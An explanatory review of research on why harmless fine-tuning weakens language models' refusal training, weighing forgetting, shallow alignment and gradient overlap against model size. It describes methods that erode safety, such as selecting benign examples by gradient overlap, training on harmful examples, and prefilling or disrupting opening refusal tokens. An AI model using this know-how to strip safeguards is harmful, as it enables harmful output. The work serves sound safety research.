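# Model size as a test of why fine-tuning erodes safety training

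## How can harmless fine-tuning weaken safety, and why would model size help explain it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on new examples to suit it to a particular job, such as answering a firm's customers or solving maths problems. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, malware or weapons, but fine-tuning can undo part of that training. The resulting rise in compliance with harmful requests is called safety erosion. It can happen even with benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content. Screening the data may not prevent this because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes, toxicity filters can catch overtly harmful training data but let harmless examples through.

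Researchers disagree about why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. Three explanations recur in the literature, and comparing the erosion across model sizes might be one way to choose between them.

### How a chat model learns to refuse, and what further training changes

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters, also called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Some of that text is harmful, and a pretrained model will often produce similar material on request. Developers then train the model for safety. Supervised fine-tuning gives it sample responses to imitate, including refusals. Preference methods then push it towards responses that people rate more highly, either through a reward (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or directly from pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation, or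 DPO). Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the pretrained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests, while the safety-trained chat version gave none.

Fine-tuning for a particular job comes after safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works commercially. A provider safety-trains a model, a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts the result. The provider is then responsible for a model whose last round of training data it did not choose.

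Every stage relies on the same operation, the gradient step. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it should produce. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here θ is the weights before the step, θ′ the weights after it, z a training example, ℓ the loss and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The training program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Nothing in the rule protects behaviour that the new data do not exercise. The weights that help solve a maths problem also help process a request for bomb-making instructions, so a step that lowers the loss on the maths problem can change the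 response to the request.

### Measuring refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For K test requests h₁ to h_K it is

ASR = (1/K) Σ S(f(hᵢ))

where f(hᵢ) is the model's response and S equals 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. The name comes from security research and fits benign fine-tuning badly, since nobody is attacking anything. Some papers speak of a harmfulness rate when there is no attacker, but the arithmetic is the same.

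Studies differ in how they count unsafe responses. Some use keyword matching, which counts a response as unsafe if it lacks stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", while others have another language model judge the response. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies forbid. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the harmfulness rate. For one fine-tuned model on those requests, keyword matching gave a rate of 44.6% and the judge 31.8%. Another of the paper's models scored 16.1% with the judge on the same requests and 5.2% with keyword matching on AdvBench, a public set of 520 requests. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, which makes it hard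 to assemble a size trend from published figures.

Chance adds to the difficulty. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning run with five random seeds. In the worst case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed.

### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues set out mainly to study deliberate attacks, but their more surprising result came from harmless data. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one epoch on two common instruction datasets. The datasets were Alpaca, which has about 50,000 instructions with machine-written answers, and Dolly, which has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. The researchers first removed examples that looked safety-related, so that the data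 would not teach harmful behavior or reinforce refusals.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on Dolly, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2 and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples, chosen to weaken safety, led to much higher rates of 80.0% for Llama-2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

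For Llama-2 on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the batch size. These are the harmfulness rates after one epoch:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size, and smaller batches generally increased it as well. The suggested reason is that larger and less stable updates move the weights further from the safety-trained starting point. Smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, which may explain part of their effect. One epoch on 50,000 examples takes about 3,100 steps with batches of 16 and about 390 with batches of 128. However, training for more epochs did not increase the harm. Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 16.7%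 after three epochs and 13.0% after five.

Later work has confirmed the effect and changed the estimate of its size. Fraser and colleagues found a substantial increase when they paired Alpaca and Dolly with each of two newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report an ASR of up to 85.7% after only 100 benign examples, in models that started near zero. But Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. With better settings, they cut the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%. The same approach left higher ASRs in other models: Qwen2.5-3B fell from 63.5% to 13.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-3 from 49.0% to 18.3%. The choice of data also mattered, since samples from a third instruction dataset, ORCA, caused almost no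 erosion. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also provides evidence that settings matter, reporting that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

In the original experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more safety than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, but this comparison can't establish a size trend. The two models came from different companies and had different safety training, and OpenAI's service let the researchers set only the number of epochs. Researchers can also no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 Turbo half of the experiment in the ordinary way. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of the model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers cannot start new jobs on the company's self-serve fine-tuning platform. Evidence about size will therefore have to come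 largely from models whose weights are public.

### Three explanations that can all be true

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill or behaviour because training on new data overwrites the weights that supported it. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues mentioned it as a possible cause of the erosion of safety training. Alssum and colleagues attribute the erosion to it, treating refusal as an old task and the customer's data as a new one.

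Shallow alignment is safety training that changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response. Refusals tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and a response that begins that way usually stays safe. Qi, Panda and colleagues propose that fine-tuning therefore only needs to disrupt these opening words for the model to return to its pretrained tendency to answer.

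Harmless examples can weaken safety when training on them changes a model's weights in much the same way as training on harmful examples would. This similarity is called gradient overlap. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used it to select 100 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on them raised its attack success rate to 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples.

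These explanations are compatible. Forgetting is an outcome, and gradient overlap may be its cause. Alssum and colleagues test a method that shows the connection. It compares the gradient of the customer's data with the gradient of stored refusal examples and intervenes when the two point in opposing directions, because a step that helps the customer's task would then raise the loss on refusals. A few hundred such steps would result in forgetting. Shallow alignment would explain why a small change in the weights is enough. He and colleagues found that gradients from the first few tokens of a response were the most informative for identifying damaging examples, as one would expect if refusal depends heavily on those tokens.

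The list is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues propose that safety training steers the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards a refusal in the last layers, and that fine-tuning disrupts this steering but leaves the representation intact. A size trend that fits none of the three explanations may fit an explanation like this one.

### What a size trend could show

Model size is a convenient test because developers release similar models in several sizes, and a researcher can fine-tune each one in the same way. Knowing why erosion happens also matters in practice, because most of the experiments above used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and whether their results hold for much larger models depends on the cause.

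A trend counts in favour of one explanation over another only if the two make that trend unequally likely. Write T for the observed trend and A and B for two explanations, treated for the moment as exclusive. Then

odds of A over B after seeing T = odds before × P(T | A) / P(T | B)

If erosion shrinks as models grow, that trend favors forgetting over gradient overlap only if forgetting makes it more likely than overlap does. To use made-up numbers, if the trend has a probability of 0.8 under forgetting and 0.7 under overlap, observing it raises the odds of forgetting over overlap by a factor of only about 1.14. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the factor is 4. Since forgetting and overlap may be two descriptions of one process, their predictions about size may well coincide.

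The probabilities rest on extra assumptions. If forgetting explains the erosion, then erosion might fall with size, because a larger network has more spare capacity and new data would overwrite less of what it learned before. Alssum and colleagues do not make this prediction, which assumes that the larger model received equally thorough safety training and that a given learning rate disturbs large and small models to the same degree. The figures for Llama-2 show how much the learning rate can matter at a single size. If erosion rose with size, forgetting might be the wrong explanation, or one of those assumptions might be false.

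If gradient overlap is the main cause of safety erosion, benign examples with little overlap should be safe to train on. Guo and colleagues found comparable damage from examples with high conflict, low conflict and no selection at all, and concluded that conflict is sufficient for erosion but not necessary. However, their ranking may have missed the overlap that matters. In work by He and colleagues, the prediction failed because of how they measured overlap. When they ranked Alpaca examples by similarity to harmful data alone, the lowest-ranked produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the top-ranked. When they also accounted for distance from safe refusals, the lowest-ranked produced a rate of 3.8%.

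### Three things that go by the name of scale

Writers cite studies of different quantities as evidence about "scale". Model size means the total number of parameters in a model, not the amount of pretraining data or the number of parameters that fine-tuning updates.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) studies rebound, the tendency of an aligned model to return towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further. Rebound grew with model size across Qwen models, and with the amount of pretraining data across versions of one small model, TinyLlama, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Because the TinyLlama versions are all the same size, only the Qwen experiment is evidence about model size.

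The number of updated parameters depends on the method. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains small additions to them. For an m × n weight matrix W, it learns an m × r matrix B and an r × n matrix A, where the rank r is small, and the model uses W + BA. With r = 4 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

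Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied these quantities separately, on translation and summarisation. They fitted the loss after fine-tuning with the formula

L = A · X^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data, X is whichever other quantity they were varying, and A, E, α and β are fitted constants. A larger α means that increasing X helps more. Model size usually had a larger α than pretraining data, and the α for the number of LoRA parameters was close to zero. This concerns how well a model learns a new task and not how much safety it loses, but it is good reason to doubt that the three quantities are interchangeable.

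Evidence on whether LoRA preserves safety better than full fine-tuning is mixed. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found more erosion on Alpaca with LoRA (25.2%) than with full fine-tuning (16.1%), but they used the recommended settings for each method, which gave LoRA a learning rate five times as high and batches one-eighth the size. Kim and colleagues trained on Dolly and found much less erosion with LoRA (3.7%) than with full fine-tuning (16.0%). Guo and colleagues report that LoRA preserves refusal when the fine-tuning set is small, but less so as the set grows.

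LoRA also complicates comparisons between model sizes. For a square matrix with n rows, the trained share is 2r/n, where r is the rank, so at a fixed rank the share shrinks as the matrix gets wider. Zhang and colleagues considered the share similar across their models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. Over a wider range, a study that keeps the rank constant would vary both the model's size and the fraction of the model it trains.

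## Do larger models forget less?

If fine-tuning weakens safety because the model forgets how to refuse, then whatever makes a model forget less should also protect its refusals. Larger size may be one such factor. Researchers have mostly studied how size affects the forgetting of other skills, such as recognising images, answering exam questions and predicting ordinary text. Larger models usually forget less of these skills, although one prominent study found the opposite, and the benefit depends on how the model was trained.

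### How new training damages an old skill

Suppose a network has learned an old task, and its weights θ* sit where the loss on that task is about as low as it can go. The loss is nearly flat there, so the first small step of new training does almost no harm. The harm builds up as the weights move further away. For a displacement Δ, the old task's loss is approximately

L_old(θ* + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ*) + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

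where H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. Doubling a displacement quadruples the damage. Direction matters too, since a move in a direction with no curvature costs the old task nothing.

Extra weights can make it possible to learn a new task without losing an old one, but they don't guarantee it. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the old task needs w = 1 while the new task needs w = 3. Learning the new task then means losing the old one. With two weights, suppose the old task needs w₁ + w₂ = 2 and the new task needs w₁ = 3. The pair (3, −1) satisfies both. But training on the new task alone, starting from (1, 1), changes only w₁ and ends at (3, 1), where the old task fails. If the new task instead depended only on a third weight that the old task didn't use, training on it would leave the old task intact.

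A larger network might therefore forget less for two reasons. It has more spare capacity, so more settings of its weights satisfy both tasks. It may also represent the tasks in directions closer to orthogonal (perpendicular), so that training on one barely disturbs the other. Spare capacity is not enough by itself, because nothing in the new data favours (3, −1) over (3, 1). Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√n, so they are nearly orthogonal when n is large. But real tasks share words, facts and grammar, so their directions are far from random, and only experiments can show whether they become closer to orthogonal as models grow.

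### Larger pretrained models usually forget less

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) tested whether larger image classifiers forget less. They pretrained networks on about 14 million labelled images and then fine-tuned them on two tasks in turn. Task A was to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and Task B was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on Task A while it learned Task B, and one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

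A network can also forget little because it has learned little of the new task. To allow for this, the researchers trained each network at several learning rates and recorded its accuracy on both tasks during training. They could then compare how much of Task A each network kept at the same accuracy on Task B. Larger networks kept more in both architectures tested, and this also held on other datasets, including house numbers and clip art.

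The benefit of size depended on pretraining. Networks of 14 to 63 million parameters that started from random weights showed no clear benefit from being larger. They also forgot more than pretrained networks did, even when the researchers stopped the pretrained networks' training on Task A early so that both kinds began Task B with the same accuracy.

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' internal features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture just before it classifies it. They measured how far the features of two classes overlap:

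S = Tr(Θ_AB Θ_ABᵀ) / √( Tr(Θ_AA Θ_AAᵀ) · Tr(Θ_BB Θ_BBᵀ) )

Here Θ_AB holds the inner products between the features of class A and those of class B, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and S is zero when the two sets of features are orthogonal. In one network of 42.5 million parameters, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it. Among pretrained networks, both overlap and forgetting fell as size rose. This is a correlation, and the paper presents orthogonality as only a partial explanation.

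The same networks forgot much more of their pretraining task. The smallest vision transformer classified 27% of the pretraining images correctly at first, 19% after fine-tuning on the animals and vehicles, and under 1% after fine-tuning on house numbers. The largest scored 48%, 43% and 30% at the same three points. Larger vision transformers again forgot less, but size did not help in the other architecture, where every network from 14 to 63 million parameters fell below 0.3% after fine-tuning on house numbers.

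The paper's test of language models is only preliminary. It covers models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, each trained first on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best joint performance on the two improved with model size. This is weak evidence that larger models forget less, because a larger model would probably do better on both kinds of text even if it forgot just as much.

### A formula for forgetting in language models

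Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in language models directly, as the rise in loss on the pretraining text. They pretrained five models with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They then applied full fine-tuning in 12 domains, such as mathematics, emails and computer code, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text. In some runs they injected a little pretraining data into the mix. The 1,500 runs fit this formula well:

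L_pt = L⁰_pt + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L⁰_pt and L_pt are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the model size, and p is the fraction of pretraining data in the mix. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting rises with the amount of new data and falls with model size.

For scientific papers, the fitted values were α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1,523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens and no injected data, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. More than half of the largest model's rise comes from the constant E, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to the learning rate. Fine-tuning used a higher rate than the end of pretraining, which they say undid some of the benefit of having lowered it. In this domain, the smaller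 models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress.

The formula also relates model size to rehearsal (continued training on the old material). Adding one pretraining example to every 99 new ones (p = 1%) makes the factor 1 + Bp equal to 6.44, so it reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

Two design choices make the effect of size hard to isolate. The researchers gave each model roughly 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also set the fine-tuning learning rate at one-thirtieth of the peak pretraining rate, which was lower for the two largest models. But the learning rate can't explain the whole trend. A version of the formula fitted only to the three smaller models, which shared a peak rate, predicted the larger models' loss after fine-tuning with an average error of 0.83%.

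### Spare capacity or sheer size?

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied model size and pretraining text separately. They start from estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of this size on English for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. The model lost more English for the same gain in Spanish when it had been pretrained for longer, which is consistent with it running out of capacity.

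They also pretrained models of different sizes until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned each towards the same loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. This is the cleanest evidence that size helps, because the comparison equalises both the starting level and the amount learned. It still doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because a larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, so it has spare capacity both from having more parameters and from having trained on less.

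If limited capacity causes forgetting, the number of pretraining tokens per parameter may predict forgetting better than model size does. If a developer trains models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same text, the smaller one gets 70 times as many tokens per parameter. It might then forget more because it has little capacity left. Marek and colleagues also found that rehearsal reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Rehearsal worked even when the model generated the text itself, provided the model had some spare capacity.

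Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, propose a further reason why size might help, based on pretraining. Once a model has enough capacity to learn its common tasks well, those tasks produce only weak gradients, which no longer overwrite features learned from rare examples. In one experiment on small artificial networks, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned the task each time it appeared and forgot it before the next, while wide ones retained more of it and built on it. Huang and colleagues do not extend their argument to fine-tuning or safety, but safety examples are also a small part of a chat model's training, and benign fine-tuning resembles one long gap in which they never appear. A larger model may also start with a lower loss on a customer's data, so fine-tuning on that data would change its weights less.

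Larger models can still forget earlier training, however. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image networks first on random labels and then mainly on real ones. Wider networks generally reused fewer of the units most active in the first phase, yet networks of every size ended with low accuracy on the random labels. The second phase was four times as long as the first and never repeated the original examples.

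### A study in which larger models forgot more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an openly available language model, on five tasks in succession, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Their forgetting score FG is the average relative drop from the original result:

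FG = (1/M) Σ (R₀ − R_m) / R₀ × 100%

where R₀ is the score before fine-tuning, R_m is the score after the m-th task, and M is the number of tasks. The researchers then averaged FG over the tests in each category. These are the results for general knowledge and reading comprehension:

| Model size | Knowledge, before and after | FG | Reading, before and after | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 18.0% |
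| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 26.8% |

On general knowledge, forgetting rose steadily with model size and almost doubled from the smallest model to the largest. The trend was less regular on reading comprehension and reasoning. On reading comprehension, the 3-billion-parameter model forgot the most. On reasoning, forgetting (FG) was 6.7% and 6.5% for the two smaller models and 11.1% and 13.6% for the two larger ones.

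This trend is much less alarming given the scores before and after fine-tuning. The knowledge questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and every model ended close to that. The 7.1-billion-parameter model could lose more because it started 8 points above chance, while the smallest started only 2 points above. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the larger models' higher starting scores may explain the result.

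Reading comprehension is better for comparing the models because all of them ended above 25%, the score that guessing gives on that test. The margin above 25% roughly measures a model's real ability. The smallest model lost 81% of that margin, and the others lost 71%, 73% and 66%, in increasing order of size. By this measure, which Luo and colleagues do not use, larger models forgot a somewhat smaller share. The largest model also had the best final score in all three categories.

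Training history mattered at least as much as size. LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B have the same number of parameters, but Alpaca had already received general instruction training. LLaMA's FG on general knowledge was 34.6% and Alpaca's was 18.1%, a wider gap than between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

The same difficulty arises with safety. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests can have a larger drop in refusals than one that refuses 60%, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that its safety training was more fragile. A size comparison is hard to interpret without refusal rates from both before and after fine-tuning.

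### Training more parameters is not the same as having more

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, reports that forgetting grows with the number of parameters that fine-tuning updates. The experiments varied the number of update steps, up to 260, and the LoRA rank, from 8 to 256. The change in rank changed the number of trainable parameters 32-fold. Every experiment used the same model, Llama 2 7B chat, so the finding gives no direct evidence about model size.

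Kalajdzievski also measured forgetting in an unusual way, by comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions on Wikipedia text with the original model's, regardless of which was right. This catches changes that an accuracy score can hide. After fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a dataset of instructions with answers, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as before on only 67.2% of the questions.

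Forgetting turned out to depend mainly on how well the model had learned the new data. With L_f for forgetting and L_ft for the loss on the new data, the relation was close to a straight line:

L_f = −c · L_ft + s

where c and s are constants for each dataset. Rank and the number of steps mattered mostly because they changed L_ft. Kalajdzievski infers that larger models forget more, as Luo and colleagues had reported, because they fit the new data better. The experiments can't confirm this, since they involve only one model size. But the suggestion may help to reconcile the evidence. Luo and colleagues trained each model for the same number of epochs, whereas Marek and colleagues trained towards the same loss, which removes any extra forgetting that comes from learning the new task better.

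Kalajdzievski also tested Llama 2's safety guardrails with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, reading the responses by hand. The original model refused 32 of them, the model fine-tuned on 100 recent news articles refused 24, and the model fine-tuned on OpenOrca refused 16. Both fine-tuned models used the lowest LoRA rank, 8, which had caused the least forgetting on Wikipedia text.

The sample is small, but in both fine-tuned models every change was from refusing a request to answering it. If losing and gaining a refusal were equally likely, eight changes would all go the same way only about once in 128 tries. It is unclear why the original model refused only 64% of the requests, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found almost no harmful answers from the same model. The difference may come from how the researchers formatted the requests or judged the responses.

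The two datasets also damaged the model in different ways. Training on the news articles substantially reduced accuracy on the science questions but removed only a quarter of the refusals. Training on OpenOrca removed half of the refusals but left accuracy almost unchanged. Kalajdzievski attributes this to OpenOrca training the model to follow instructions, which carries over to harmful ones. If so, the loss of refusals is not a reliable measure of how much else the model has forgotten.

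### Size may help only when features stay put

Theory may explain why size helps in some experiments and not in others. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that widening a network, by adding units to each layer, greatly reduces forgetting. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that this benefit disappears if the networks train to high accuracy on each task.

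In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trace the disagreement to how much training changes a network's internal features. In lazy training, the features hardly change, and the network learns by combining them differently. In rich training, also known as feature learning, the features change to suit the new task.

Whether a wide network is lazy depends on how the designer scales its output and learning rate. For a network of width N, the change in features during training is proportional to γ/√N, where γ is a number that divides the network's output. Under one common convention, γ = 1, so the change shrinks towards zero as the network widens. Another convention sets γ = γ₀√N, which cancels the effect of width and leaves a change proportional to γ₀. A researcher can then choose the amount of feature learning independently of width.

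Graldi and colleagues trained small image networks on a sequence of tasks under both conventions. Wider networks forgot less when width made training lazier, but width made no difference when the amount of feature learning stayed the same. As they raised γ₀, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then climbed steeply. Beyond that threshold, extra width no longer helped. The networks performed best across all tasks at a γ₀ of about 0.1, since very lazy networks forgot little but learned the new tasks poorly.

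For two tasks and a squared-error loss, the paper gives the rate of forgetting exactly:

dF/dt = −Σ e_old · K · e_new

F is the rise in the old task's loss and t is training time. The sum runs over pairs of one old and one new example, and each e is the gap between the correct output and the network's output. K is the inner product of the two examples' gradients, so it measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. This gradient overlap drives forgetting in this setting, and if K is zero for every pair, the old task's loss does not rise. In very wide lazy networks K stays fixed throughout training, while in rich training it changes as the features change.

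This account also fits the results of Ramasesh and colleagues. When Graldi and colleagues gave their networks a more varied first task, the networks learned features that were useful for later tasks and changed little afterwards. The networks had become effectively lazy, and greater width again reduced forgetting. A chat model's pretraining is far more varied than that of any of these networks, so harmless fine-tuning might leave most of its features in place, in which case larger models should forget less.

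However, high learning rates and long training push a network towards the rich regime. Larger models might therefore keep more of their safety training when fine-tuning is short and uses a low learning rate, but lose this advantage when it is long or uses a high one. This prediction extends the theory of Graldi and colleagues, who did not test language models or refusals. Depth is a further complication, because larger language models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. Earlier work on image networks found that extra width reduced forgetting but extra depth did not.

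### What forgetting predicts for refusals

If refusals are forgotten in the way that pretraining knowledge is, safety erosion should shrink as models grow, and the formula of Bethune and colleagues can be used to estimate by how much. Across their 12 domains, α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81. Leaving aside the constant E, the rise in loss on refusals would therefore be between 2 and 6.5 times smaller in a model ten times as large, given the same data. The larger model's attack success rate should also rise less, though not by the same factor, because a small change in loss can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Bethune and colleagues do not make this prediction, and it extrapolates from models no larger than 1.27 billion parameters.

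The argument depends on whether larger models forget less, and some of the evidence suggests that they do. A model learns refusal after pretraining, as it did Task A in the experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues, and larger pretrained networks retained Task A better. The results of Huang and colleagues also suggest that larger models retain what they learn from few examples for longer.

But refusals might fade quickly even in a model that is large enough to keep its general knowledge. A customer's harmless data contain ordinary language and facts, which rehearse part of what the model learned in pretraining, but they usually contain no refusals. Refusals therefore miss out on rehearsal, and 1% of it can reduce forgetting as much as a sixfold increase in model size. Kalajdzievski's test is a small example of safety and reasoning eroding to different degrees, since the dataset that did less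 damage to reasoning did more damage to safety.

Rebound could reverse the prediction, so that larger models lose more of their safety. Models learn to answer harmful requests in pretraining, and safety training may suppress that tendency without removing it. Larger models would then preserve the tendency better because they forget less of their pretraining, and fine-tuning could bring it back more readily. *Language Models Resist Alignment* found that rebound grew with size in Qwen models, which would fit this explanation.

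## Does safety training reach deeper into the response in larger models?

Shallow alignment, unlike forgetting, gives no direct reason to expect larger models to keep more of their safety training. If refusals depend on the first few tokens, extra size protects a model only if its safety training also reaches further into the response. There is little reason to expect this, since depth seems to depend mainly on what the training rewards, though the evidence on size is thin.

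Depth here means position in the response, not in the layers of the network, where Guo and colleagues locate the damage from fine-tuning.

### Measuring depth one token at a time

At each point in a response, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. KL divergence measures how far one such set of probabilities is from another. If P comes from the safety-trained (aligned) model and Q from the pretrained (base) model, then

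D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v. The result is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when P favours tokens that are unlikely under Q. As a made-up example, suppose a response can only begin with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure". If the aligned model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.99. If the two models split a later choice 60–40 and 50–50, it is only 0.02.

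In their 2024 paper on shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each token of an answer, they measured how far an aligned model's next-token predictions diverged from its base model's, given the request and the answer so far. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned models' predictions were close to those of the base models, which had no safety training.

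Later work found the same pattern in a newer model. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.5 near the end. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports the largest differences in roughly the first ten tokens. A simple linear layer could reproduce almost all of the difference in those tokens, but less of the smaller differences in later ones. Safety training therefore also changes later tokens, but much less.

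The opening has so much influence because base models can already continue a refusal once it has started. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than how a model begins its responses.

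The usual training methods also give a model no reason to learn more than that. People who write sample refusals do not start with half of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, harmful continuations are too rare to attract a penalty. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

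Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the opening token h₁, and leaving the probability of everything after it as high as before.

### What fine-tuning does to the opening

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked the changes at each token position. The loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

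The gradients were also largest on the first tokens for two harmless datasets, SAMSum (summaries of conversations) and SQL Create Context (questions turned into database queries). Ten steps of fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% on SAMSum and to 13.6% on SQL Create Context. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%. The first ten steps therefore accounted for 86% of the increase on SAMSum and 90% on SQL Create Context.

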